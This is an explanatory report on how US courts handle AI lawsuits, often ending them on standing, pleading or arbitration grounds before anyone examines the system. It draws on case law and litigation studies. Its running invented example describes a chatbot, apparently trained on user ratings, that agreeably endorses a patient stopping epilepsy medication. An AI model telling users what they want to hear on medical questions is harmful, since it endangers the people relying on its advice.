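# Why courts decide AI cases without examining the AI, and what that means for accountability

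## The stages of a lawsuit and what it means to examine an AI system

Lawsuits over artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States are mostly ordinary civil cases, in which a plaintiff (a person, company or public body) claims that a defendant broke the law and asks a court for money or an order. The defendant may be the developer, which built the AI system, or the deployer, which uses it on other people or on their behalf, as a bank does when it screens loan applicants with software. The procedure and most of the law in these cases are older than the technology. The law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman argued in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (2024) that courts already regulate AI through such cases, because their rulings decide who can seek redress for an injury and what counts as one.

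Many AI cases end without anyone in court learning how the system behaved. The plaintiff may have no right to sue in that court, a statute may bar the claim, or the law may recognise only human authors. A ruling on such a ground, called a threshold ruling, ends or narrows a case without requiring the judge to find out what the AI system did. A ruling on the merits decides whether the defendant broke the law and caused the harm.

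In an invented case, Daniel Marsh, who has epilepsy, spends three weeks asking a chatbot made by a company called Tarnwick whether he still needs his medication. Some replies endorse stopping. Marsh stops, has a seizure on a staircase and breaks his back. He brings a design claim, meaning a claim that Tarnwick built the product in an unreasonably dangerous way. He argues that the company trained its model on users' ratings and so rewarded replies that agree with the user.

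### From complaint to appeal

Marsh starts by filing a complaint. According to *Civil Cases*, an overview by the U.S. federal courts, a complaint describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it, shows that the court has jurisdiction (the power to decide the case) and asks for relief. Marsh writes his without any information from inside Tarnwick, using only his phone, the company's public statements and whatever journalists have found.

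Tarnwick will probably start by filing a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case on the complaint alone. The U.S. Courts guide to civil cases for reporters lists the usual arguments: the court lacks jurisdiction, the papers were delivered improperly, the law recognises no such claim, or the plaintiff lacks standing (roughly, a concrete injury that the court can remedy). The judge reads very little besides the complaint, and a judge who considers outside material must normally convert the motion into one for summary judgment, a later stage with its own safeguards. *The Exception to Rule 12(d)* (2022) discusses the main exception, which covers documents that the complaint incorporates by reference. If Marsh's complaint quotes three of the chatbot's replies, Tarnwick may be able to show the judge the whole conversation.

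At this point the judge assumes that Marsh's factual allegations are true in order to decide whether the law would then entitle Marsh to a remedy. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this assumption even to allegations that are doubtful in fact, and added that a case may go on even if a savvy judge thinks proof is improbable.

*Twombly* also requires the facts in a complaint to make the claim plausible. The claim need not be probable, but the facts must raise a reasonable expectation that evidence will turn up once the plaintiff can demand it. In that case, telephone subscribers had sued the regional phone companies descended from AT&T for conspiring not to compete. They inferred a conspiracy mostly from the fact that the companies had behaved alike and stayed out of one another's territory. The Court held that this was not enough, since companies acting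 separately out of self-interest would have done the same. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that the standard covers all federal civil cases and set it out in two steps. The judge first puts aside statements that merely assert a legal conclusion, then takes the remaining facts as true and asks, using experience and common sense, whether they support a reasonable inference that the defendant is liable.

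Marsh's statement that "the chatbot was defectively designed" is a conclusion and does not help his complaint. The dates and wording of the replies are facts, and so is a company blog post about training on ratings. Even with these facts, Tarnwick can adapt the argument that won *Twombly* and say that a few bad replies would be expected from a badly designed system but also, occasionally, from a well designed one. Marsh needs more facts that point to bad design, and most of the evidence for them is on Tarnwick's servers. Under *Iqbal*, a plaintiff whose complaint falls short cannot get even limited access to the other side's documents.

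It is debatable how much harder this made things for plaintiffs. Four justices dissented in *Iqbal*, including David Souter, who had written *Twombly* and thought the majority misapplied it. A 2011 memorandum on the later case law, posted by U.S. Courts, found no sign of a dramatic change in how judges applied the standard. It cited an appeals ruling, also by Souter, that a complaint can survive on a "plausible but inconclusive inference."

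When a judge dismisses a case against a chatbot company or allows it to proceed, the judge has found nothing about the chatbot. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man detained by federal officials after the September 11 attacks, described beatings in a Brooklyn jail. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out his claims against the attorney general and the FBI director, but wrote that his account, if proved, could show unconstitutional misconduct by other officials.

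If the court does not dismiss the complaint, the case moves to discovery, in which each side can demand documents, data and sworn testimony from the other. This is the first stage at which Marsh's lawyers could see Tarnwick's training records. The judge sees only what the parties bring to court, often in disputes over what each side must hand over. The public sees less, because reporters have no right to attend depositions (sworn questioning outside the courtroom) and, as U.S. Courts explains, what the parties exchange is not part of the trial record.

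Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* gives the test as "no genuine dispute as to any material fact". The judge can now look at evidence, and Florida Justice's summary of the rule mentions depositions, documents, electronic data and affidavits. A party that still lacks essential facts can ask for more time to get them. If a reasonable jury could decide a material fact either way, the case goes to trial, even if the judge finds one side more convincing.

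Evidence about a machine-learning model usually needs an expert to interpret it. The judge reviews the expert's data, method and reasoning to decide whether to admit the testimony, often at a separate hearing. The current text of Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as reproduced by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, requires the side offering the testimony to show that it more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) adds that, since a 2023 amendment, judges should also check that experts do not overstate what their methods support. A judge could exclude the testimony of an expert who tested this year's Tarnwick model when Marsh had used last year's.

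Trial is normally the first stage at which anyone decides what happened. A jury, or a judge sitting alone, hears the admissible evidence and decides whether the plaintiff's account is more likely true than not.

The loser can appeal, usually only after the case is over, and the appeals judges work from the trial court's record. A dismissal ends a case, so it can be appealed when the file contains only the complaint, while a refusal to dismiss usually can't be appealed until the case ends. Since appeals rulings are the ones that bind other courts, a good part of the binding law on AI probably comes from cases in which nobody had gathered evidence.

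The parties can settle at any moment, even while the jury is deliberating, and the terms often stay private. Trials have become rare. Federal district courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and 1,681 of them, or 0.4%, reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. In 1990, 9,263 cases, or 4.3%, reached trial. The share was between 0.5% and 0.7% in every year from 2020 to 2024, according to an earlier edition of the table. More than three-quarters of the cases closed in 2025 ended after some court action but before the pretrial stage. These figures cover every kind of federal civil case, and a plaintiff with an AI case starts with roughly the same odds of reaching trial.

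### Why threshold questions come first

Long before AI, judges were dismissing cases without discussing the thing in dispute, and they have respectable reasons for doing so. The practice may still look evasive when a judge dismisses Marsh's case without mentioning the model.

In 1995 an environmental group sued a small Chicago manufacturer that had failed since 1988 to file required reports on hazardous chemicals. Nobody disputed the failure, but the Supreme Court ended the case in *Steel Company v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) because nothing the group asked for would repair an injury of its own. The penalties, for instance, would go to the Treasury. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that judges must confirm their jurisdiction before they turn to the merits. The Constitution gives federal courts power only over "cases" and "controversies", and judges who rule outside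 that limit take power that belongs to the other branches. Scalia traced the rule back at least to 1804, when the Court set aside a judgment at the request of the losing plaintiff because he had failed to show that the lower court had jurisdiction.

Several appeals courts had been skipping hard jurisdictional questions and deciding the merits when the merits were easy and the same side would win either way. Scalia rejected this "hypothetical jurisdiction" because it produces hypothetical judgments. Justice Stephen Breyer, in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for Better Environment*, objected that the Constitution imposes no rigid "order of operations", and asked who benefits when judges puzzle over an intractable jurisdictional question for no practical gain. Justice Clarence Thomas (2023), in *Waleski v. Montgomery, McCracken, Walker & Rhoads, LLP*, complained that several appeals courts still assume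 jurisdiction when the doubt arises from a statute rather than the Constitution, but the Supreme Court declined to take the case. This dispute matters little for AI plaintiffs because the shortcut applies only when the merits are easy, and whether a company designed a model defectively is rarely an easy question.

The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Sinochem* (2007) that judges have leeway to choose which threshold ground to consider first, so a judge with one hard threshold question and one simple one can dismiss the case on the simple one without deciding the hard one.

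Jurisdiction explains only part of the pattern. Neither the rule that an author must be human nor Section 230, the 1996 statute under which courts do not treat online services as the publisher of what others provide, affects a court's power to hear a case. Judges take up such questions early because they can often answer them from the complaint, and because waiting is expensive. In *Twombly*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited an estimate that discovery accounts for as much as 90% of the cost of a lawsuit when the parties use it actively. The Court wanted groundless claims dismissed before that spending began, because a plaintiff with a right to discovery can extract a settlement by threatening to use it.

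The last reason is judicial minimalism, the practice of deciding no more than the case requires. If Marsh agreed to private arbitration when he signed up, a judge who enforces that agreement doesn't need to decide whether the chatbot was dangerous, and has no evidence for doing so. Solow-Niederman lists minimalism among the considerations that shape AI law even though they seem to have nothing to do with AI. She also warns of judges who generalise from unrepresentative facts, which is a fair argument for keeping rulings narrow. The drawback is that many courts can face the same question about a system without any of them answering it.

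### Five levels of examination

A scale from 0 to 4 measures how far a court got in examining an AI system, separately from who won. Marsh's case can end at any point on the scale.

At level 0, the opinion doesn't describe the system, and the court knows only that Tarnwick sells some kind of software. The judge enforces the arbitration clause in Tarnwick's terms of use, and the opinion discusses the sign-up screen and the button Marsh pressed.

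At level 1 the court has only allegations. The judge refuses to dismiss the case and recounts what the complaint says about the three weeks of conversation, the ratings and the agreeable replies. This account comes entirely from Marsh's lawyers, who have never seen the inside of the product, though it can run for pages and read like a technical description.

At Level 2, the court has seen internal documents or logs. The full log shows that 4 of 61 replies endorsed stopping the medication and that several others urged Marsh to see a doctor. In an email from the month before release, a Tarnwick employee warned that the model tended to agree with users on medical questions. The court now knows what the chatbot told this user and what the company knew, but not whether 4 in 61 is typical or whether a different way of training would have done better.

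At level 3, someone independent of the company has tested the system. Marsh's expert obtains the version Marsh used, runs 2,000 conversations with simulated patients and finds an endorsement in 9% of them. In a variant trained without the ratings, the figure is 1%. The rate and the comparison bear closely on the central question in a design claim, though Tarnwick's expert will point out that the test used simulated patients rather than Marsh himself.

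At level 4, a judge or jury has made findings. A jury might answer "yes" when asked whether the design was defective and whether it caused the fall, or a judge sitting alone might write forty pages on why one expert was more convincing than the other. Both count as level 4, but an engineer could learn a great deal from the judge's explanation and almost nothing from the jury's answer. A case can reach level 4 without going through every earlier level, because a jury can decide it on emails and testimony even if nobody has tested the model.

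The wording of an opinion usually gives the level away.

| Level | What to look for in the opinion |
|---|---|
| 0: not described | "lacks jurisdiction"; "must arbitrate"; "we need not reach" |
| 1: alleged only | "plaintiff alleges"; "taken as true"; "plausibly"; "at this stage" |
| 2: documents or logs seen | "the record shows"; citations to exhibits, depositions or chat logs |
| 3: independently tested | an expert's test, with the model version, the number of trials and the results |
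| 4: findings made | "the court finds"; "the jury found"; "by a preponderance of the evidence" |

Some phrases in court rulings are misleading. "The court finds that plaintiff has plausibly alleged a defect" belongs to level 1, even though it uses the word "finds." "A reasonable jury could find" is a phrase used at summary judgment, and it doesn't mean that anyone has found the fact. An "undisputed" fact is one that the parties chose not to contest, and it may not have been checked. A judge who grants a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until a fuller hearing or a trial, may have heard real evidence, but any findings are provisional.

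### Alignment and three meanings of accountability

Alignment is the degree to which a system reliably does what its makers and users legitimately intend, including when nobody is watching. Tarnwick did not intend its chatbot to encourage patients to drop their medication, so the four replies look like a failure of alignment. But reliability concerns the whole range of a system's behaviour, and a court decides about one injury. A level 1 ruling does not measure alignment, and a log at level 2 shows one instance of failure. A level 3 test begins to measure alignment, but because testing is a form of watching, it cannot directly show how the system behaves when nobody is watching.

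Whether lawsuits hold anyone accountable depends on what "accountable" means. It can mean that the injured person is compensated, as when Tarnwick pays for Marsh's broken back. It can mean that the public gets an explanation of what the system did and why. Or it can mean that the company has a reason to change the system, because it expects to lose more by leaving the model alone than by fixing it. The scholarship that Solow-Niederman draws on similarly divides the purposes of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, into redressing injuries, revealing problems and deterring future harm.

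A lawsuit can easily achieve one of these without the others. If Tarnwick pays Marsh two million dollars in a confidential settlement, Marsh is compensated but the public gets no explanation. Whether Tarnwick then retrains the model depends on how many more such claims it expects, and on whether a warning label or a tighter arbitration clause would prevent them for less money. A judge could also publish detailed findings and award one dollar, the kind of nominal sum courts give when a defendant did wrong but caused almost no harm. Punitive damages, which U.S. Courts describes as both a punishment and a warning to others, are meant to influence future conduct, but the company chooses how to respond. An injunction can require a specific change, but the judge has to know enough about the system to say what should change.

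## How often court opinions describe the AI system at all

Level 0 should be the easiest level to count, since it only requires checking whether each opinion says what the technology was. *Visible to the Court* (2026), by Yu, Hutson and two colleagues at the University of Washington, comes close to doing this for the federal courts. It sorts two decades of opinions by topic, technology and type of party. Its counts are the best available, but it is easy to read too much into them.

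The team searched GovInfo, the government's free repository of federal court opinions, for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and kept only opinions where either term appeared in the first ten pages. The last search, in April 2026, returned 727 opinions. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559.

The researchers developed the topic categories by hand, starting from law professor Ryan Calo's list of policy problems and revising it over five rounds of ten opinions each. They dropped some of Calo's categories for lack of cases, having found no litigation about certifying AI as safe and little about machines taking jobs. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then labelled the remaining opinions. Two people checked its work by labelling 50 random opinions themselves. The team measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two labellers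 agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.86 for topics and 0.94 for technologies and parties. These scores are high, but the check was small. Only 22 of the 559 opinions concern discrimination, so a random 50 would contain about two of them.

The largest group, 217 opinions, concerns AI used in the litigation itself. Typically a party has filed a document written by a chatbot and the judge is deciding what to do about it. The legal profession was also the largest category in *Beyond Regulation* (Assunção, 2025), accounting for 92 of 500 cases from 39 countries and jurisdictions. Reports that "AI cases" are soaring therefore partly reflect lawyers and litigants using chatbots.

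Without that group, 342 opinions remain. (The paper gives two conflicting sets of topic percentages, but both leave 342.) In 136 of these, or 40%, the judge never says what kind of AI was involved. In *Pritchard v. Thompson*, a patent case, the judge describes the technology only as "AI-enabled dash cameras". Among the rest, 44 opinions involve generative AI, 39 involve systems that predict or decide things about people, and smaller groups involve computer vision, face recognition and recommendation algorithms.

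An opinion is left out of the 40% if it so much as names a type of technology. If a judge sent Marsh's case to arbitration after one sentence about "a generative AI chatbot", the opinion would count as specifying the technology, though the court had learned nothing about it. The share of opinions at level 0, which leave the system unexamined, is therefore probably well above 40%, but nobody knows by how much.

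But many of these judges had no reason to describe the system. Intellectual property accounts for 135 of the 342 opinions, and some of those disputes would look the same in any industry. In one, two makers of dental software fought over similar branding. In another, a company accused someone of breaking a non-compete agreement. No one has counted how often judges in ordinary trademark or contract cases fail to describe the product, so there is no baseline for the 40%. The system's behaviour is most likely to matter in the 38 opinions on harmful conduct and the 22 on discrimination, together about 18% of the 342. Even the "harmful conduct" group includes a case in which a company sought payment for the use of its AI service.

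### Incidents that have no matching cases

Yu and Hutson also compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms and failures, as it stood in March 2026. They found no clear counterpart in the opinions for two categories of incident. One covered 261 incidents, 26% of the total, in which a system failed or proved unsafe, and the other covered 84 incidents of disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. Intellectual property was the subject of 135 opinions, but the nearest category in the database had only two incidents.

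Discrimination accounts for a larger share of the incidents in the database than of the court opinions. The database has 147 incidents of unfair treatment or unequal performance across groups, or 15%, while 22 of the 342 opinions, or 6%, concern discrimination. The paper gives 4.69% for the opinions, which makes the gap look wider, because its total also includes opinions about AI in litigation.

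The result on system failures bears most directly on alignment, but it is also the least reliable. A single coder matched the two lists by comparing category descriptions, and nobody searched for lawsuits about the 261 incidents. If a self-driving car fails to detect a pedestrian, the database can record a system failure, but the family will sue for negligence or a defective product, and the opinion will be classified under "harmful conduct". Some of the 261 may well have reached court under another category. The database also includes incidents from any country, and *Identifying Key Issues in Artificial Intelligence Litigation* (Raghupathi, Saharia and Kulkarni, 2025) points out that the database depends on media coverage, which favours famous failures.

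The finding on discrimination is better supported. Raghupathi and colleagues searched Westlaw, a commercial legal database, for state as well as federal cases, and included terms such as "algorithm" and "automated decision". Of their 347 cases, 19, or 5.5%, concerned algorithmic bias. Another 33 concerned automation in employment, which includes hiring tools, so the true share may be somewhat higher. Their largest category, data breaches and cybersecurity, had 116 cases. The Washington team has no equivalent category, so the share of any one topic evidently depends a good deal on who sorts the cases.

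Yu and Hutson attribute the mismatch to the legal claims available. People can sue only over something the law already treats as a wrong, so lawsuits cluster where a statute provides a clear claim or set damages, even if AI does more harm elsewhere. Illinois, for example, has a biometric privacy statute that lets people sue companies for collecting the geometry of their faces without consent. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the face recognition made mistakes, or even how it worked. Of the 25 opinions on biometric systems, 23 raise privacy issues. Negligence normally requires an actual injury, so people can't sue for negligence over a dangerous system that has only had near misses.

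If this is right, plaintiffs' lawyers often leave the AI system out of a case before any judge rules, by choosing claims they can prove without it. This explanation fits the biometric cases well and the discrimination cases less well. The researchers suggest that Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination, often requires proof of intent, which is hard to find inside an opaque algorithm. But Title VII also allows disparate-impact claims, which challenge a practice that harms one group more than others, whatever the employer intended. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) includes such claims in its survey of AI litigation. Something else must be keeping discrimination cases scarce, perhaps that many applicants never learn that software rejected them.

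### What the sample leaves out

Marsh's case would enter the Washington sample only if he sued in federal court, the judge wrote an opinion, and one of the two search terms appeared in the first ten pages. The sample would miss state court cases, settlements, rulings from the bench without a written opinion, and opinions that use "algorithm" throughout instead of either search term.

Some of these gaps probably inflate the 40%. A judge who writes about a "ranking algorithm" or a "risk score" has at least said what the system does, but the search finds that opinion only if it also contains one of the broader terms. A jury can reach a verdict without the judge writing an opinion, so a case could get to level 4 and be missing from the sample. Disputes over evidence are also easy to miss because many appear only in interim orders, deep in poorly indexed case files, according to *Barriers to Evidence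 in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*. On the other hand, a case that settles in the first month also leaves no opinion, and the court has learned nothing from it.

The numbers also depend on how strictly researchers filter their search results. The Washington team kept 77% of the opinions it found. In Bloomberg Government's *Appellate AI Litigation Explosion Hinges on Three SCOTUS Opinions* (2025), two lawyers found 69 federal appeals opinions since 2016 that mention AI, and judged AI legally relevant in only 27 (39%). One long dispute can also produce several opinions. Raghupathi and colleagues removed 252 of their 661 records as duplicates or near-duplicates, often because the same case appeared more than once.

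### Nobody has counted how AI cases end

*Visible to the Court* states in its conclusion, as a finding, that rules such as those on standing and arbitration often ended claims before any court had considered the harm. Earlier, the paper says only that many cases "may be decided" on such grounds. The researchers told GPT-5 to be specific about outcomes, but they published no count of dismissals, settlements or trials. Their main example is *Force v. Facebook*, in which an appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claims. They say the pattern recurs across their data, particularly for recommendation systems, but only 27 of the opinions involve platforms sued over AI-driven systems. The claim is plausible, but it is best cited as an impression from reading the opinions.

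No published study or database appears to count how AI lawsuits in general end, whether by dismissal on a particular ground, by settlement or at trial. Several projects collect cases that could be used for such a count. One is George Washington University's Database of AI Litigation (*DAIL*), which follows cases from the complaint onward, even if no judge ever publishes a decision. It contains about 260 cases, according to GW Law's *Shaping Artificial Intelligence and the Law*. DAIL's founder, Robert Brauneis, said in GW Today's *A Database from GW Law Informs Users on Litigation Relating to AI* (2023) that anyone who waits for published decisions may be a year or two behind.

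The consulting firm J.S. Held was tracking 426 cases by mid-2026, but its report *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) gives only the number of filings and their subjects. The website ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) maps 139 copyright suits against AI companies and marks which were settled or dismissed, but it doesn't total them. Assunção coded cases by issue, court and year. Raghupathi and colleagues removed words such as "motion" and "order" from their texts as noise, which makes sense for finding topics but removes most clues to how a case ended.

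Official statistics don't supply the missing information, since the federal courts have no category for AI cases. Their outcome codes are also crude. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who sue without a lawyer, uses three federal codes for dismissals: failure to pursue the case, lack of jurisdiction, and "Other Dismissal". In one comparison group, 40% of the cases ended under the last code, which would probably cover both dismissals under Section 230 and dismissals for thin allegations.

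The one exception is securities class actions, in which shareholders claim that a company misled them. Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026) passes on dismissal rates from the consultancy Cornerstone Research:

| Year of filing | AI-related cases dismissed | Other cases dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 38% | 56% |
| 2022 | 33% | 51% |
| 2023 | 57% | 46% |

There are too few cases to support the suggestion by Cooley, a law firm, that courts dismiss more of these cases because they have become more familiar with the subject. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) counts 34 AI-related cases from the start of 2023 to mid-2025. Twelve are from 2025 and, by Cornerstone's count, 15 are from 2024, which leaves seven from 2023. The 57% dismissal rate is therefore four cases out of seven. If one of those four had survived, the AI rate would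 again have been below the rate for other cases.

The Law360 article also looked at nine rulings on motions to dismiss, and in all nine the judge granted the motion at least in part. This result is not directly comparable to the 62% of motions granted in securities class actions generally over the past decade, because that figure counts partly granted motions as denials. The article concluded that AI cases were no more likely than average to survive a motion to dismiss.

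Some of these rulings had little to do with AI. One judge dismissed a case about a chip-power company's expected deal with a customer, partly because the company had expressed hopes rather than made promises. In *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, shareholders said that Tesla had exaggerated what its self-driving technology could do. The judge dismissed the claims without deciding what the cars could do, because the complaint lacked specific facts from the time showing that the technology fell short of Tesla's statements.

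### Few civil cases of any kind reach trial

U.S. Courts' *Table C-4* shows that the 0.4% trial rate for federal civil cases varies widely by type of suit. One category of personal-injury cases accounted for 162,125 closures, about 40% of the total, but only 115 trials. Without that category, the overall rate rises to 0.6%.

| Type of federal suit | Cases closed | Reached trial | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
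| Patent | 3,685 | 59 | 1.6% |
| Trade secrets | 630 | 9 | 1.4% |
| Civil rights in employment | 10,185 | 98 | 1.0% |
| Copyright | 7,835 | 21 | 0.3% |

At the usual trial rate for copyright cases, the 139 suits against AI companies would produce less than one trial. Even at the patent rate, J.S. Held's 426 cases would produce about seven. Ordinary trial rates are therefore enough to explain a shortage of AI trials. Securities class actions also end early. NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (2026) counts 105 resolved in the first half of 2026, of which judges dismissed 65 and the parties settled 40.

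Many AI cases are also too recent to have ended. In 2025, the median securities class action took 1.6 years to be dismissed or 3.3 years to settle. J.S. Held recorded 73 new AI cases in the first half of 2026.

The available figures don't establish that AI cases end early more often than other civil cases. But when an AI case does end early, people outside the company may know less about the product than they would in other cases. If Marsh had fallen from a defective ladder, an engineer could have examined it, or bought another of the same model, without Tarnwick's help. A chatbot, however, runs on the company's servers, and the company may have replaced the version Marsh used by the time the case closes.

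## Standing, jurisdiction and arbitration

A federal judge will first ask whether the plaintiff has an injury, and Marsh's broken back is one. The full test for standing has three parts, which McMahon, a federal trial judge in New York, restated in *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2024). Marsh's injury must be concrete, particular to him and either actual or imminent. It must also be likely that Tarnwick caused the injury and that a court order would remedy it.

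The judge applies the test separately to each remedy. Marsh can clearly ask for damages, but an order making Tarnwick retrain the model is harder to get, because Marsh has stopped using the chatbot and the order would mostly protect other people. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked at a traffic stop could seek damages but not a ban on chokeholds, because he couldn't show that officers were likely to choke him again.

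### What counts as a concrete injury

The leading case on concrete injury, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), involved bad software. TransUnion, a credit bureau, offered businesses an alert when a customer's name matched a US Treasury list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. The software compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of people who were not on the list. After an alert kept Sergio Ramirez from buying a car, he sued on behalf of everyone in the same position. The class had 8,185 members, according to Quimbee's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, and TransUnion had sent the credit reports of 1,853 of them to potential creditors. A jury found for the whole class.

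The Supreme Court voted five to four to let only those 1,853 people keep their main claim. Justice Brett Kavanaugh asked whether the injury closely resembled a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. Telling a lender that someone may be a terrorist resembles defamation. For the other 6,332 people, the alert had stayed in TransUnion's files. Greenberg Traurig's *No Concrete Harm, No Standing* explains that the Court found no tradition of suing over that. The risk that TransUnion would send out the reports later didn't entitle them to damages either, although a risk that is imminent and substantial enough can support an injunction.

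Justice Thomas dissented, joined by the Court's three liberals, and stressed that Congress had decided such misdeeds deserved redress, SCOTUSblog reported. Most of the class had won at trial but lost on standing, a threshold question, even though the majority assumed that TransUnion's procedures were unreasonable.

### Two publishers with almost the same complaint

On the same day in February 2024, two sets of news publishers sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Raw Story and AlterNet brought one case and The Intercept the other, with the same lawyers. Both sets of publishers alleged that OpenAI had violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) by stripping "copyright management information", such as titles and authors' names, from thousands of articles before training on them. The DMCA forbids removing this information when the remover has reason to know that doing so will help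 or hide infringement. OpenAI later called the complaints "near-identical", according to Raw Story's *Notice of Motion* (2025).

Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed Raw Story's case in November 2024. On damages, she held that removing credits from an article causes no concrete harm unless someone then disseminates the article. The publishers also sought an injunction, arguing that ChatGPT might reproduce their work without credit. McMahon thought this unlikely, because ChatGPT "synthesizes the relevant information in its repository into an answer" and the repository is enormous.

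That claim is about how a language model behaves, and half the motion depended on it. How often a model repeats a passage depends heavily on the prompt and on how many copies of the passage are in the training data, and the judge had no measurements of either for these articles. The publishers had given her little evidence, citing outside statistics about plagiarism by an earlier version of ChatGPT but no example involving their own work.

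The publishers may have had better material by then. McMahon had let discovery go ahead while she considered the motion, and Raw Story says OpenAI handed over copies of the publishers' articles as they appear in its training sets. The judge, properly confined to the complaint, was deciding the case at level 1 although the parties were already at level 2.

Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same court, heard The Intercept's case and let the publisher file a more specific complaint before he ruled. A list that OpenAI had published for one training set counted 6,484 web addresses from The Intercept's site, and the publisher's data scientist had got ChatGPT to reproduce parts of three articles. Rakoff (2025), in *The Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc*, found a concrete injury. He treated the DMCA as adding a right to the property rights authors already had. TransUnion's files had to reach a third party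 because the Supreme Court was comparing the harm with defamation, but interference with property does not require disclosure to anyone. OpenAI objected that no ordinary user would type the data scientist's prompts, and called the injury "purely imaginary and fabricated". Rakoff answered that this was an argument about the merits.

The two judges reached different results on standing mainly because they read the law differently. The publishers' lawyers at first suggested that the added facts might explain the difference, but Rakoff barely used the three reproduced passages in deciding standing. The passages mattered at the next step, when he decided whether OpenAI plausibly knew that removing credits would help users infringe. After his full opinion came out, Raw Story told the court that the two decisions could not be reconciled.

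Raw Story then asked to amend its complaint, and McMahon refused in April 2025. On the same day, at OpenAI's request, a judicial panel assigned the copyright cases against the company to one judge, Sidney Stein, partly to prevent inconsistent rulings. The next day Stein ruled that the New York Times had standing to bring a similar claim. Raw Story asked him to reach the same conclusion in its case, but Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, declined to reopen the dismissal, which he treated as final.

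On December 4, 2026, the federal appeals court in New York threw out the dismissal and ordered the trial court to accept an amended complaint (Raw Story, 2026). The vote was two to one, according to *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026). Judge Richard Wesley wrote that the publishers had plausibly alleged that OpenAI made unauthorised copies of the articles while removing the credits, and that this was a sufficient injury. The majority left open whether removing credits is an injury by itself, so its reasoning is narrower than Rakoff's. Judge Dennis Jacobs objected in dissent that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if the credits had stayed attached. His objection has some force, since the majority identified copying as the injury but the claim is about removal.

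The appeal depended on what OpenAI's software does to an article when it extracts the text. Keller's *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance* (2026) reports that at the March hearing, one judge was surprised that OpenAI's lawyer couldn't explain whether the system had duplicated the articles. The court accepted the publishers' version as plausible, which was all it had to decide. The case is back at the complaint stage two years and nine months after the publishers sued.

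### What the programmers in Doe v. GitHub had to show

In 2022, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in *Doe v. GitHub* over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on code that the programmers had published under licences requiring attribution. Judge Jon Tigar, in California, ruled in May 2023 that they could not seek damages for copied code, because none of them had pointed to an instance of Copilot reproducing their own. They could still seek an injunction, because Tigar thought the risk to them was substantial. He relied on GitHub's own estimate, cited in the complaint, that about 1% of suggestions contained a longer snippet matching the training data.

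McMahon rejected much the same argument from Raw Story eighteen months later. The judges may simply have disagreed, but the programmers also had a stronger statistic, since it came from the company and described the product they were suing over. Solow-Niederman notes that Tigar dismissed the programmers' privacy claims because they hadn't identified any sensitive information at issue, and treats this as typical of courts, which credit "visceral and vested" harms and tend to miss others.

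The programmers then prompted Copilot themselves and got back modified versions of code that some of them had written. In January 2024 these examples gave those programmers standing to seek damages, but their DMCA claims failed because Tigar read the statute as covering only identical copies, and Copilot had changed the code slightly. On that reading, the claim fails if a model copies a function but renames a few variables.

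The programmers argue in the *Doe 1 Appellant Brief* (2025) that the statute does not require an identical copy. At the hearing in February 2026, the appeals judges questioned how to draw the legal lines, according to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (2026). They had not ruled by May.

### Dangers that have not yet hurt anyone

Suppose another Tarnwick user gets the same advice as Marsh and throws her pills away, but her sister retrieves them before she misses a dose. The user was not injured, so she has no claim for damages. The expert who found the dangerous reply in 9% of simulated conversations has no claim either, although that test is the best evidence anyone has about the model. Private plaintiffs usually can't sue over a dangerous property of a system until it injures an identifiable person.

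The rule predates chatbots. In *Birdsong v. Apple* (2009), iPod owners complained that the device could play at up to 115 decibels, loud enough to damage hearing. The federal appeals court in California held that they lacked standing because none of them said they had lost hearing or were about to. Plaintiffs sometimes claim instead that they paid too much for an unsafe product, and some courts accept that as an injury. A paying Tarnwick subscriber could make this claim, but the case would then be partly about the price of the subscription.

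Defenders of the rule usually argue that courts should not give advisory opinions. In 1793 the justices of the Supreme Court refused to answer legal questions from President Washington's administration about American neutrality, and federal courts have declined to rule on hypothetical disputes ever since. The policy makes sense in the case of the expert with the 9% figure, because a judge would have to guess how many real patients ask such questions, how many would act on the answer, and whether Tarnwick's next version had already fixed the problem. An injured plaintiff provides at least one set of facts to check the theory against, and has a reason to look for more.

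That argument is a weaker defence of *TransUnion*. Only the further harm to the 6,332 people who lost was hypothetical. They had false alerts in their files, Congress had given them a right to sue, and a jury had already heard the evidence.

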